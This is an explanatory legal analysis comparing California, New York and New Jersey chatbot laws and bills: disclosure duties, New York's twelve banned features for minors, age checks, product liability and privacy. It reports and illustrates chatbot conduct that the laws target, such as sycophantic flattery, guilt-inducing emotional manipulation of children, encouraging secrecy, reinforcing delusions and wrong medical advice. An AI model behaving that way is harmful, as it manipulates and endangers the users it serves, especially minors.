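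SB 903 would affect companion chatbots more directly. It would forbid anyone from offering psychotherapy through one, including by claiming that the chatbot is a therapist. By mid-September, the legislature had passed the bill and it was awaiting the governor's decision. It became law unless he vetoed it by 30 September.

AB 1609, which Newsom signed on 28 September, covers the customer service bots that SB 243 exempts. Companies will have to disclose when a customer service representative is a chatbot. If a customer asks for a person, a large business will have to try in good faith to provide one within 15 minutes or else schedule an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). A shop whose returns bot is exempt from SB 243 may therefore still have to give customers a notice much like the one SB 243 requires.

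### One 15-year-old in December 2026 and July 2027

SB 243 requires an operator that knows a user is a minor to tell them that they are talking to AI and to remind them to take a break after three hours. The user can ignore the reminder and keep chatting, and the law allows the character to remember earlier conversations, say it missed the user and say it loves them. If a user writes that they don't want to be alive, the operator's protocol must refer them to a crisis service, but nobody has to tell a minor's parents. A minor who claims to be an adult would still get the referral but might never see the break reminder.

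In July 2027 she has a new phone, which her father set up with her correct age, so the app receives a signal that she is between 13 and 15. The character no longer recalls yesterday's conversation. She may not be able to reopen it either, because the law's express allowance for continuing saved conversations covers only users aged 16 and over. The operator must take reasonable measures to stop the character from saying it loves her. Her session ends at five. The law sets no minimum break, so she could start another immediately, but after a total of two hours the app must stop for the day.

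If she writes about suicide, she still gets a referral. If the operator judges the threat credible and imminent, it must also either notify her father through his linked account and tell her it is doing so, or connect her directly to a crisis line. If there is no linked account, it must connect her to the crisis line. Her father could lengthen the sessions, turn the memory back on or block the app. At six o'clock she could still open a different company's chatbot, because the daily limit counts only chatbots controlled by the same operator.

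## What New York requires

Article 47, in force since November 2025, gives AI companion users of all ages two basic safeguards. Governor Hochul signed Article 48 in October 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bars twelve kinds of features for minors and for anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked. It also covers general-purpose chatbots, so it will change far more products than Article 47 did.

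### Article 47's two duties, in force since November 2025

New York first requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address a user's expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, according to Public.Law's copy of the statute, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (2025). When the system detects such an expression, it must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. Apart from that referral, the law doesn't define which efforts are reasonable, as the law firm Davis Polk points out in *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*.

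California's SB 243 also requires a referral, but its protocol must prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide, and the operator must publish the protocol's details. New York's protocol applies to what the user writes. If a companion gave a suicidal user the hotline number and then discussed suicide methods, New York would have to argue that the operator had failed to "address" the user's words.

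The second duty is to notify users that they are not communicating with a human. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025), the operator must do this at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. SB 243 requires a general notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and three-hour reminders only for known minors. New York's notices go to all users, a difference that Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* also notes.

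If a man opens a companion app at eight in the morning and chats until noon, he should see the notice at eight and again by eleven. The operator doesn't have to repeat it if he returns for an hour in the evening. But Davis Polk notes that the law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins, so it is unclear whether the three-hour period restarts if he stops for lunch and resumes the same conversation at one.

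The attorney general can enforce both duties and seek civil penalties, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. Neither duty gives minors extra protection, so an AI companion may tell a 14-year-old that it loves her if it also reminds her every three hours that it isn't human.

### The twelve features that Article 48 bars from January 2027

The statute, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features". The table sorts them into five groups. The sample replies are illustrations and do not come from the law.

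| Group | What the chatbot may not do | A reply that would probably break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be human or to have feelings | Suggest that it is a human or living individual or character, or that it experiences human emotions; deceive minors about being a machine without sentience | "I was so lonely while you were at school." |
| Simulated relationships | State or imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, or the role of an authority figure; simulate companionship in other ways that the attorney general identifies | "As your therapist, I'd like to see you every night." |
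| Flattery and emotional appeals | Flatter the user or behave sycophantically; present answers as its own opinions or make emotional appeals; raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt | "Nobody else I talk to is as interesting as you." |
| Use of personal matters | Use information about the user's health, well-being or personal affairs that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session | "Did your dad calm down after last night?" |
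| Harmful or sexual content | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol; encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help; put engagement ahead of safety guardrails; produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | "Let's keep this between us." |

Several of these rules are broader than their headings. The ban on posing as a human includes fictional characters, so a chatbot could not play a detective for a 15-year-old if its replies suggested that the detective was alive. Read literally, the ban also covers a history app that lets pupils interview Abraham Lincoln. The rule on opinions applies even when the user asks for an opinion. A chatbot could tell a teenager that most critics prefer the first film in a series, but saying that it prefers that film too would be risky.

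Lawyers and commentators disagree about how far the law bans simulated companionship. The law firm Fox Rothschild lists it as a feature that the law prohibits outright. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, in the newsletter Popular AI (2026), says the ban covers only designs that the attorney general identifies by regulation. The second reading fits the text better, because the provision begins with "any other design feature" and ends with "as identified via regulations". If it is right, the provision will ban nothing until the attorney general issues those regulations, though the separate ban on implying a personal relationship would apply in the meantime.

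A system qualifies as an AI companion under Article 47 only if it asks emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user. The Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, has observed that Article 48 prohibits the same behaviour. From January, a company that gives a minor a chatbot meeting Article 47's definition will therefore be breaking the law. Article 47 will continue to apply alongside Article 48, mainly for the benefit of adults.

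### The limit on memory

Brinsa notes that the twelve-hour rule restricts the use of personal information but not its storage, and that the law doesn't define a session. If a child closes the app at four o'clock and reopens it at five, the chatbot may already have to ignore what she said about her parents' divorce.

California's Adam's Law will also switch memory off by default for younger children, but a parent can switch it back on. Article 48 has no exception for parental consent or for safety, and the lack of a safety exception could work against its purpose. If a boy writes one night that he wants to die, the chatbot is not allowed to use what he wrote in a new session the next afternoon. The operator could keep a warning flag outside the chatbot and argue that the flag isn't a companion feature, but it would be safer for everyone if the law stated this explicitly.

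### How the age check works

Under the statute, an operator may provide the twelve features to a user in New York only if the user is not a "covered minor" and the operator has used an accepted method to determine this.

A covered minor is a user the operator actually knows is under 18, so the first condition alone would give companies an incentive not to ask users their age. The second condition removes that incentive. Fox Rothschild concludes that although the law refers to actual knowledge, it in effect shifts the burden to operators to establish users' ages before offering the features.

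An operator that knows nothing about a user has only a weak argument that it has "determined" that he is not a covered minor. The determination has to come from an accepted method of age assurance, meaning a way of establishing or estimating whether someone is a minor. The law's backup rules also refer to a user's "minor or adult status", not to what the operator knows.

Actual knowledge still matters after the age check. If a 17-year-old passes a face scan as an adult, the operator has met both conditions and may give her the full chatbot. If she then asks for help with her eleventh-grade chemistry, the operator might have actual knowledge that she is a minor and have to withdraw the features. The statute doesn't specify whether an operator is considered to know what a user tells its chatbot.

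Yanes (2026) reports in Newsday, in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, that companies must verify users' ages. They can avoid this requirement, however, by removing all twelve features for everyone, which would be reasonable for a homework app. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot will probably verify ages, because otherwise it would have to give adults a product that expresses no opinions and doesn't retain information about their personal affairs from one day to the next.

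### Which checks count

Article 48 uses the accepted methods from Article 45, the SAFE for Kids Act, a 2024 law that restricts addictive social media feeds for minors. The attorney general released the final rules for that act on 28 July 2026, but the act takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. If the rules also take effect that day, chatbot operators will spend most of January under Article 48's backup rules, which apply whenever the attorney general's rules are not in effect.

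The backup rules require a reasonable method of checking age that guards against circumvention and keeps little information. An operator may accept a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The operator must delete the information it collected immediately after the attempt to check age, unless another law requires keeping it.

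ZwillGen's *New York’s Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) describes the final rules for social media as a framework for judging whether a method of checking age is accurate, reliable and protective of privacy. The rules don't prescribe a technology. The check can be quick. In *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*, Vielkind (2026) interviewed Andy Lulham of Verifymy, a company that checks ages by scanning faces or looking up email addresses. The email lookup checks where the address has been used before, and use with a mortgage provider or utility company, for example, suggests an adult. It doesn't read anyone's messages. An adult whose email address has no such history may have to try another method.

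### The case for the law

State senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor, developed it with Attorney General Letitia James and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*. Supporters mainly argue that the danger comes from the product's design as well as from bad answers. According to Brinsa's summary, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when a young user turns away from them, so that guilt keeps the child talking. A rule against harmful content would not cover this, because each sentence could be harmless on its own.

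Common Sense Media also argues for covering general-purpose chatbots. *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), its fact sheet on an earlier draft, says that children who start with schoolwork and move on to personal topics are more likely to take the replies as advice from a trusted friend. This is the best argument for Article 48's wide definition, because a law limited to companion apps would not protect a child who confides in a homework assistant.

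In the group's 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 72% had tried an AI companion, and 52% used one regularly (a few times a month or more). About a third found the conversations as satisfying as those with real friends, and a third said something a chatbot did had made them uncomfortable. As Popular AI notes, the survey measures use and cannot show that chatbots caused harm. Yanes cites a separate study by the research organisation RAND, which found that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had turned to chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Some of them may have received good help. The numbers show that a bad design would affect many minors, but the supporters rely mostly on individual cases, such as Adam Raine's, for evidence of harm.

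Bloomberg Government reports that the Assembly passed the bill unanimously. After the signing, James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, called it "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country". His organisation helped write the bill, so his praise carries less weight.

### Encouragement or flattery?

Even people who share the law's aim have trouble saying what it forbids. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said several categories were broadly worded or undefined, and questioned "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". Brinsa repeats two of the forum's examples.

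In one, a chatbot tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The forum asks whether this is encouragement or prohibited flattery. The law also separately bars outputs suggesting that the chatbot has human emotions, such as pride. "Telling someone was a good decision" avoids suggesting an emotion but is still praise. A cautious operator would have the chatbot drop the praise and suggest an adult to talk to, but a frightened child might find that reply cold.

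In the other example, a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The natural reply is "Don't eat that, you told me you're allergic." The law fairly clearly forbids this reply, because it uses health information from an earlier session. The chatbot could still say that the bar contains peanuts and that people with allergies should avoid it, if it would say the same to anyone. The example is better evidence that the memory rule is too broad than that it is vague.

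Popular AI explains that an earlier draft of the flattery rule targeted flattery that took priority over the user's safety, but the final text has no such condition. Saying "That's a smart question" could therefore violate the law as signed, though it was almost certainly acceptable under the draft.

It is also unclear whether one bad reply is enough to violate Article 48. The law refers to "design features" that generate the listed outputs "at any point" during an interaction. An operator could argue that a feature is something it built, and that a stray compliment is only a malfunction. The state could answer that "at any point" covers even a single output. Adam's Law in California would usually excuse an operator that had taken reasonable measures, but Article 48 contains no such defence. New Jersey's A5607 would not excuse a careful company either, although its liability rule depends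 on an injury and Article 48's prohibitions do not.

### The industry's objections

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had also opposed California's SB 243, asked Hochul to veto the bill. CCIA (2026) argued that companies could not tell in advance whether their products complied, and that the law would effectively eliminate personalised tutoring, creative writing and special education tools that use emotional engagement. According to Brinsa, Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, made a similar complaint about tutoring and coding tools and raised First Amendment concerns.

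Parts of the letter are unconvincing. CCIA quoted wording from an earlier draft. It also warned that a ban on encouraging users to "self-isolate" could block public health advice, but the term appears in a clause about secrecy and avoiding help. CCIA wanted the law to protect only children under 13, which would exclude every teenager in the Common Sense Media survey.

The point about tutoring is stronger. A good tutor praises progress and remembers a pupil's trouble with fractions, and it is unclear whether that trouble is one of the "matters personal to the user" that a chatbot must forget. An operator could seek the exemption for research or technical assistance only if its chatbot could discuss nothing else, and the law doesn't specify that teaching counts as either.

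### What the attorney general could clarify

Article 48 lets the attorney general issue any rules needed to carry it out, including before it takes effect. Such rules could define flattery or a session, or explain when a single reply counts as a feature. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026), published two days after the signing, reported finding no ruling or regulation that applied the law to a specific product.

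The text of the law can also change through a chapter amendment, which revises a law after the legislature has passed it. New York governors often use these amendments to settle disputes over a bill, and MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* mentioned this possibility in June. Unless an amendment or a rule comes first, operators will have to decide for themselves by 1 January how much praise a chatbot may give a 12-year-old.

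## Liability for injuries under New Jersey's bill

The California and New York laws mainly regulate what companies' chatbots must and must not do. New Jersey's proposed A5607 would also set rules for who pays when a chatbot injures someone. Its short liability clause has two plausible readings. An injured user might have to prove that the chatbot was defective, as in a claim over a faulty phone charger, or might have to prove only that the chatbot caused the injury.

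### Product, duty and liability despite all reasonable care

According to the official statement that Pizarro reproduced, A5607 would make a chatbot a product in product liability actions. It would also give the provider a duty to ensure that using its chatbot does not injure a user. Giella reports that, under the same clause, a provider could be liable even if it took all reasonable care in designing and distributing the chatbot, and even if it did not distribute the chatbot to the user directly.

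The model bill from Fairplay and its partners gives the full wording of the same three elements. It makes a provider liable for "any injury" that its chatbot causes a user, whether or not the two had a contract. The January and June versions of the model bill contain the same clause. New Jersey's sponsors probably kept it, but neither the official statement nor Giella's article includes the words "any injury."

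The rule on contracts matters when several companies provide one chatbot. If the bot of the shoe shop described earlier told a customer to treat her boots with a spray that burnt her lungs, she could sue the software firm that built the bot as well as the shop, even though she had dealt only with the shop.

### What the Products Liability Act requires today

New Jersey already has a statute on injuries from products, the Products Liability Act. Under New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Liability of manufacturer or seller in product liability action* (2024), a manufacturer or seller is liable "only if" the injured person proves that the product was not reasonably fit, suitable or safe for its intended purpose. The person must show that this is more likely than not, and must trace it to one of three kinds of defect:

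- A manufacturing defect, where the product departs from its own design. A chatbot might have one if an update accidentally left out a safety filter.
- Inadequate warnings or instructions.
- A design defect, which affects every copy. A chatbot trained to agree with users might have one if it also agreed with their delusions.

Most claims over chatbots would concern design. According to the New Jersey chapter of Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), written by a law firm that defends manufacturers, the plaintiff in such a claim must allege either that the product's risks outweighed its usefulness or that a practical alternative design would have reduced the harm. In a 2021 case over surgical plates and screws, a federal judge dismissed the patient's design claim because he had twice failed to allege either. A chatbot user would have to describe a safer chatbot, which would probably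 require expert witnesses and access to the company's test results.

The Act also gives manufacturers defences to design claims. Under New Jersey Statutes (2026), a manufacturer is not liable if no practical and technically feasible alternative would have prevented the harm without substantially impairing what the product was meant to do. New Jersey Courts call this an "absolute defense" in their standard jury instructions. A company could use it by showing that a chatbot cautious enough to prevent the injury would have been useless for ordinary questions.

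Another defence covers inherent dangers that ordinary users recognise, unless the manufacturer could feasibly remove them without making the product less useful. Chambers describes its use in a 2025 appeal over a Honda CR-V that drifted across the centre line and hit another car, killing both drivers. The widower of the other driver argued that the CR-V should have had the lane-keeping technology that Honda put in its more expensive models. The court ruled for Honda because drivers know they have to steer and a manufacturer need not install every available safety feature.

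AI companies could cite that case to argue that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes, and that a chatbot isn't defective merely because a competitor's has better safeguards. But a driver can see the road, while a person asking about an unfamiliar medicine may be unable to tell a fluent wrong answer from a right one. The argument would be even weaker against a user who had slowly become dependent on a chatbot, because that danger is much less obvious than the danger of letting go of a steering wheel.

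Treating chatbots as products could also take away the ordinary negligence claims that New Jersey users can bring now. The Act replaces all other claims over harm caused by a product, except claims that the company broke an express warranty. The model bill has a clause that would guard against this loss by preserving existing rights and claims, but the official statement on A5607 does not mention one.

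### Does the chatbot have to be defective?

Supporters and opponents of these bills both use the term "strict liability", which fits either reading of the clause. Under one reading, the injured person must prove a defect, as in an ordinary product lawsuit like the one over the phone charger. The other reading is far stricter because it would impose liability for any injury, even without a defect.

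Several features of the model bill suggest that liability still requires a defect. The bill classifies chatbots as products "for the purposes of product liability actions", and in New Jersey those actions succeed only if the product is defective. It preserves existing defences, including one about alternative designs, which would have little point if the design didn't matter. Its drafters' comparisons, to chargers and airbags, are to defective products. The bill lets users sue over breaches of its privacy and disclosure rules but creates no separate right to sue for injuries, which suggests that an injured user would bring an ordinary product claim.

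The references to reasonable care and contracts closely follow Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the best-known statement of American product liability law. Section 402A makes a seller liable even if the seller took all possible care and had no contract with the user, but it applies only to a product "in a defective condition". The model bill omits those words but keeps the rest of the formula.

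The best evidence for the broader reading is that the clause omits the word "defective". It creates a duty to ensure that no injury occurs and then imposes liability for any injury. If the drafters had wanted only the existing rules to apply, they could have written that chatbots are products and stopped there. Courts also tend to prefer a newer, specific statute when it conflicts with an older, general one, so A5607 might override the Act's rule that manufacturers are liable "only if" a product is defective.

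Read alone, the model bill's wording favours liability for any injury, but that would be a strange result, and a New Jersey court would have good reasons to avoid it.

If a chatbot recommends a well-kept trail to a hiker who then trips there and breaks an ankle, its provider might owe him money even though the chatbot worked properly. Honda, by contrast, owed nothing for a car that left its lane. The legislature could clarify whether liability requires a defect by adding "defective" to the clause or by stating that no defect is necessary.

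### What an injured user would still have to prove

Even on the broader reading, the user would have to prove an injury, a term the model bill does not define. The Products Liability Act's definition of harm covers physical injury, death, emotional harm and damage to other property, but not money lost on a bad investment. A user who lost her savings on a chatbot's stock tip would therefore need a court to read "injury" in A5607 more broadly than "harm" in the Act.

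The injured person would also have to be a user, which could exclude some of the worst cases. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after weeks in which ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. Under the model bill's wording, his estate could rely on the clause about injuries to users, but his mother's estate could not unless she had used the chatbot too. Her estate would have to bring an ordinary product claim, though it would still benefit from the sentence that classifies chatbots as products.

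Causation would usually be the hardest element to prove, and strict liability does not make it easier. In an opinion published by FindLaw, a federal appeals court upheld judgment against a woman who had sued a New Jersey hotel over shellfish. She had argued that the trial judge applied the wrong standard of causation and wrongly excluded her expert. Chambers reports that an appeals court overturned a $117 million verdict in a case over talcum powder and cancer, partly because the jury instructions had limited the manufacturers' argument that something else caused the disease.

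There is often a complete record of what a chatbot told a user. That record is useful evidence, but it can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. When a depressed user dies by suicide, the company can point to the illness, other people and the user's own decision. The family can answer that the chatbot discouraged the user from getting help that might have saved him. A5607 would leave that dispute to juries and experts.

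If A5607 keeps the model bill's clause preserving defences, a provider could also argue that the user had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk. A New Jersey Courts history of the state's product law describes the 1979 case *Suter v. San Angelo Foundry* as the leading decision of its period on when a user's behaviour can defeat a strict liability claim.

### Are chatbots already products?

A5607 would settle by statute a question that courts now decide case by case. The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Garcia claimed, among other things, that the chatbot was a defectively designed product. The company replied that strict product liability did not apply because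 a chatbot is software, not a tangible good.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument and let the design claim proceed, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check is a defect in the app, but a dangerously wrong answer is harder to classify because the complaint is about what the chatbot wrote.

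The ruling decided only that Garcia could continue her lawsuit, not that the chatbot was defective. In July 2025 the court refused to certify an immediate appeal, as National Law Review notes, so no higher court reviewed the question at that stage. Still, the decision fits a wider trend. Chambers compares it with the litigation over social media addiction, in which courts have looked at how a platform works and how its makers designed it rather than whether it is a physical object.

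Similar claims are now before courts in California. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports that Adam Raine's parents argue ChatGPT is a defective product that failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in February 2026. Coordination brings related lawsuits before one judge but doesn't decide who is right, and Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* made the same point about the order that began the process.

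A federal ruling of 13 April 2026 in the Soelberg case also left open whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI had asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the estate's lawsuit because the family was suing over the same deaths in state court. Seeborg refused, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

The most useful New Jersey precedent for chatbot companies is a lawsuit over an algorithm used in bail decisions. June Rodgers sued the foundation behind the algorithm, which the state used to estimate defendants' risk, after a man allegedly murdered her son days after being released before trial by a state court. According to Overlawyered's *Crime victim can’t sue over pre-trial release algorithm* (2019), a federal trial judge dismissed her claim for three reasons: the algorithm was not a product, it was not a sufficiently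 direct cause of the murder, and it was speech protected by the First Amendment.

In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, the federal appeals court for New Jersey agreed that the algorithm was not a product, in an opinion by Judge Krause (2020). The Products Liability Act doesn't define "product", so the judges used a definition from the American Law Institute, which writes influential summaries of American law. That definition covers tangible goods sold for use or consumption, and other items that are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way.

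A chatbot user could argue that their case is different because the foundation's algorithm helped courts assess defendants, while ChatGPT is a commercial service that millions of people use directly, like other consumer products. The opinion also isn't binding precedent. But a company could cite it in a motion to dismiss, and a family might spend a year or more on that motion before anyone examined how the chatbot worked. A5607 would prevent the company from arguing that its chatbot isn't a product under New Jersey law.

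A5607 would also make it easier to decide whom to sue. The Act covers only manufacturers and sellers, and companies dispute whether they are either. In *Papataros v. Amazon.com, Inc.* (2019), in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, a customer hurt by a scooter that another company had offered on Amazon's website had to argue that Amazon was a "seller." Under the model bill's definition, a company is covered if it makes a chatbot available. The Act also counts the maker of a component as a manufacturer, so once chatbots are products, a company that supplies only the underlying model might be liable if that model is defective.

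### One injury in three states

Suppose a 50-year-old man with high blood pressure asks a general-purpose chatbot whether he can take a decongestant for his cold. The chatbot tells him he can. He takes it for a week and has a stroke. The company had confirmed that he was an adult, given every required notice, maintained its suicide protocol and tested the chatbot on medical questions, with good results. It had also posted a warning below the chat window that the chatbot can make mistakes.

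In California, he would have no claim under SB 243, because the company did not violate it. But SB 243's duties and remedies add to those in other laws, so complying with it does not protect the company from other claims. He could sue for negligence, although the company's careful testing would be a good defence. He could also bring a product claim like the Raine family's. The court would have to accept that the chatbot was a product even though his complaint was about an answer it gave, and he would have to prove a defect.

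A separate California law helps him slightly. According to Olshan, since 1 January 2026 it has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company may still dispute the defect or the cause of the stroke.

In New York, neither companion law would help him. Article 47 probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot, and Article 48, which takes effect in January 2027, won't restrict what the company offers to an adult whose age it has checked. He would have to rely on general negligence and product liability law, with much the same difficulties as in California. A proposed New York law would go further by stopping some businesses from disclaiming liability for harmful or incorrect chatbot answers. The New York State Senate's text of the bill would excuse a business that corrected the information and substantially cured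 the harm within 30 days of notice, which might be possible for a wrongly quoted refund but not for a stroke.

In New Jersey today, a plaintiff would first have to overcome the bail case and then prove a defect under the Products Liability Act. If the court decided the chatbot was not a product, the plaintiff could still sue for negligence.

If A5607 became law and required proof of a defect, lawyers for a user injured by a chatbot's advice about decongestants could directly challenge the chatbot's design. They might argue that it should have checked its answer against a database of drug interactions or sent him to a pharmacist. The company would reply that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes. It might also cite its compliance with state rules, since the Act has a defence for products that meet applicable government standards. However, a rule requiring a suicide protocol does not set a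 standard for advice about decongestants.

If A5607 did not require proof of a defect, a user who had a stroke after taking a decongestant would have to prove only that he relied on the chatbot's answer and that the drug caused his stroke. The company's lawyers would then focus on arguing that his blood pressure might have caused a stroke anyway.

| Claim | Status | Could the company argue that a chatbot is not a product? | Must he prove a defect? | Must he prove carelessness? |
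|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, in any of the three states | Available now; in New Jersey, only if the chatbot is not a product | Not relevant in California or New York | No | Yes |
| Product claim in California or New York | Available now | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| Products Liability Act in New Jersey | Available now | Yes | Yes | No |
| A5607, if it requires a defect | Proposed | No | Yes | No |
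| A5607, if it covers any injury | Proposed | No | No | No |

The plaintiff would have to prove causation for every claim in the table. Because A5607 omits the word "defective", he could win in New Jersey on facts that would lose in both California and New York. If the bill included that word, it would spare him one uncertain legal argument, but the rest of his case would be much the same as in California.

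### NetChoice's objections to the Illinois bill

Illinois legislators have already heard most of the arguments about this clause while considering H.B. 5044, which uses nearly the same words on duty, injury and reasonable care (Illinois General Assembly, *Chatbot Provider Liability Act*, 2026). The Illinois bill differs from New Jersey's in two ways. It deems chatbots products "for the purpose of strict liability as other product liability actions", which ties it more closely to ordinary product law. It also expressly lets an injured user sue for actual damages, a court order and legal fees. The last action recorded on Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026) is the bill's return to the House Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, although a House committee took testimony on it in May.

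NetChoice (2026) read the Illinois clause as broadly as possible, as imposing "absolute responsibility for uncontrollable harms". It testified that fraud and negligence law already punish companies that mislead users or fail to take care, and that the legislature should fill any specific gaps in those laws. On this view, a company that did everything it reasonably could is not at fault and should not have to pay damages.

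The model bill is written from the injured person's position and is meant to supplement negligence and consumer protection law. Strict liability matters most when nobody was careless. In the stroke case, it would move the whole cost from the man, who would bear it under negligence law, to the company, which can insure against such losses and spread the cost across its customers.

NetChoice also argued that companies can't predict every way a chatbot might fail. That is a reasonable objection to blaming them for a failure but a weaker one to making them pay for it, because users are even less able to predict failures and can't retrain the model afterwards.

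NetChoice's complaint about causation is stronger. The Illinois bill does not explain when a provider "causes" an injury, and NetChoice asked what would happen if a user misused a chatbot or ignored its warnings. Courts decide such questions in other injury cases without a statutory definition, so NetChoice went too far in calling the standards "impossible". But if liability does not require a defect, judges must rely almost entirely on causation to separate fair claims from unfair ones, and the clause gives them little guidance.

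NetChoice's third objection was that the definition of a chatbot might include a page of Google search results, a Spotify playlist description or spoken directions from a GPS device. Most of these examples are unconvincing, because a list of links does not simulate a conversation. An AI-written answer above the links might simulate one, especially if the user can ask follow-up questions. Covering such answers would fit the purpose of the model bill, which was meant to cover all chatbots.

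NetChoice warned that companies would avoid building useful AI products. It offered no evidence of how many would, and the largest AI companies could probably afford a good deal of liability. A shoe shop that uses a chatbot for returns is in a harder position, because it can't inspect or retrain the model behind the bot, yet as a provider it could be liable for an injury the bot caused. It might sensibly replace the bot with a list of frequently asked questions.

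Ross Barnes, the consultant who told Giella that treating chatbots as products was the right instinct, also cautioned that rules should not lock in today's technology. A liability rule addresses that concern better than Article 48's list of banned features because it lets companies choose how to prevent injuries.

### Free speech and Section 230

New Jersey can decide what counts as a product under its own law, but it can't override the First Amendment or a federal statute. A company sued under A5607 could therefore concede that its chatbot is a product and still argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output.

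In the bail case, the appeals court wrote that extending strict liability to the distribution of ideas would raise "serious First Amendment concerns", a passage that the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy highlighted. For example, if a publisher had to pay for every injury that followed from a sentence in its books, it might stop printing books about medicine, even accurate ones.

In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was less receptive to Character.AI and Google's argument that the output of the chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), was protected speech. Conway wrote that the companies "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*). The judge was ruling at an early stage and did not reject the defence for good.

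The model bill was drafted with such challenges in mind. EPIC told Maryland legislators that their chatbot bill, H.B. 952, risked being struck down under the First Amendment unless they amended it. One advantage of the model bill's liability clause is that it does not forbid a chatbot from expressing any particular idea. A company could answer that heavy damages discourage speech as effectively as a ban. That argument would be strongest in a case like the stroke, where the product's only fault was a sentence it produced, and weakest where the user complains about a missing age check or a feature that kept him online all night.

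A chatbot company might invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which generally protects internet services from liability for content that other people post. The company could argue that its model only reassembles information from other people's websites.

The argument that Section 230 protects chatbot companies faces an obstacle in New Jersey. The federal appeals court that covers the state ruled against TikTok in a case over "Blackout Challenge" videos that the app had recommended to minors. The court held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expressive activity, so Section 230 did not protect them, according to the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group. A chatbot's output is even harder to attribute to someone else, because the chatbot composes its own sentences, while TikTok had only selected other people's videos.

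The two federal defences also conflict, because a company that insists a chatbot's answers are its own speech weakens its claim that they are other people's content. But the company needs only one defence to succeed, and the TikTok ruling may make the First Amendment the more attractive choice.

### New Jersey's other approach, in A5090

Another bill before New Jersey legislators, A5090 (the GAI Accountability Act), offers a milder model. Giella reports that a company could avoid A5090's civil penalties by showing that it had made reasonable efforts to prevent the kinds of harmful conduct the bill lists.

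A civil penalty under A5090 would punish a company, while damages under A5607 would compensate an injured person. The legislature could pass both bills. If a company had tested its chatbot well but the chatbot still helped someone commit one of the listed offences, the company might then owe no penalty under A5090 but still owe damages under A5607 to a user injured in the process.

Copying A5090's defence into A5607 would satisfy much of NetChoice's criticism, but it would also turn strict liability into something close to negligence. The man who had the stroke would again have to prove, or at least argue, that the company had not been careful enough.

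## Chat logs and personal data under New Jersey's bill

A5607's privacy rules would apply to every conversation, while its liability clause would matter only after a chatbot had injured someone. The official statement that Pizarro reproduced lists the privacy rules but gives little detail on some of them, such as the ban on processing chat logs "under certain circumstances regarding advertisements". On those points, the January version of the model bill from Fairplay and its partners probably shows what New Jersey's sponsors proposed.

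### What the chatbot may use in its answers

Suppose a woman in Trenton tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has slept badly since her separation, and asks for help. If the company that runs the chatbot also runs a shopping site and a fitness app, it could also see that she buys sleeping tablets and gets up at four most mornings.

Under A5607, the company could use that outside data to shape the chatbot's answers only if her express request made it necessary and she had given affirmative consent. For example, asking "What's wrong with my sleep, going by my watch?" would make it necessary to use her watch data. If she asked only for general advice, the company couldn't use data about her purchases to shape the answer.

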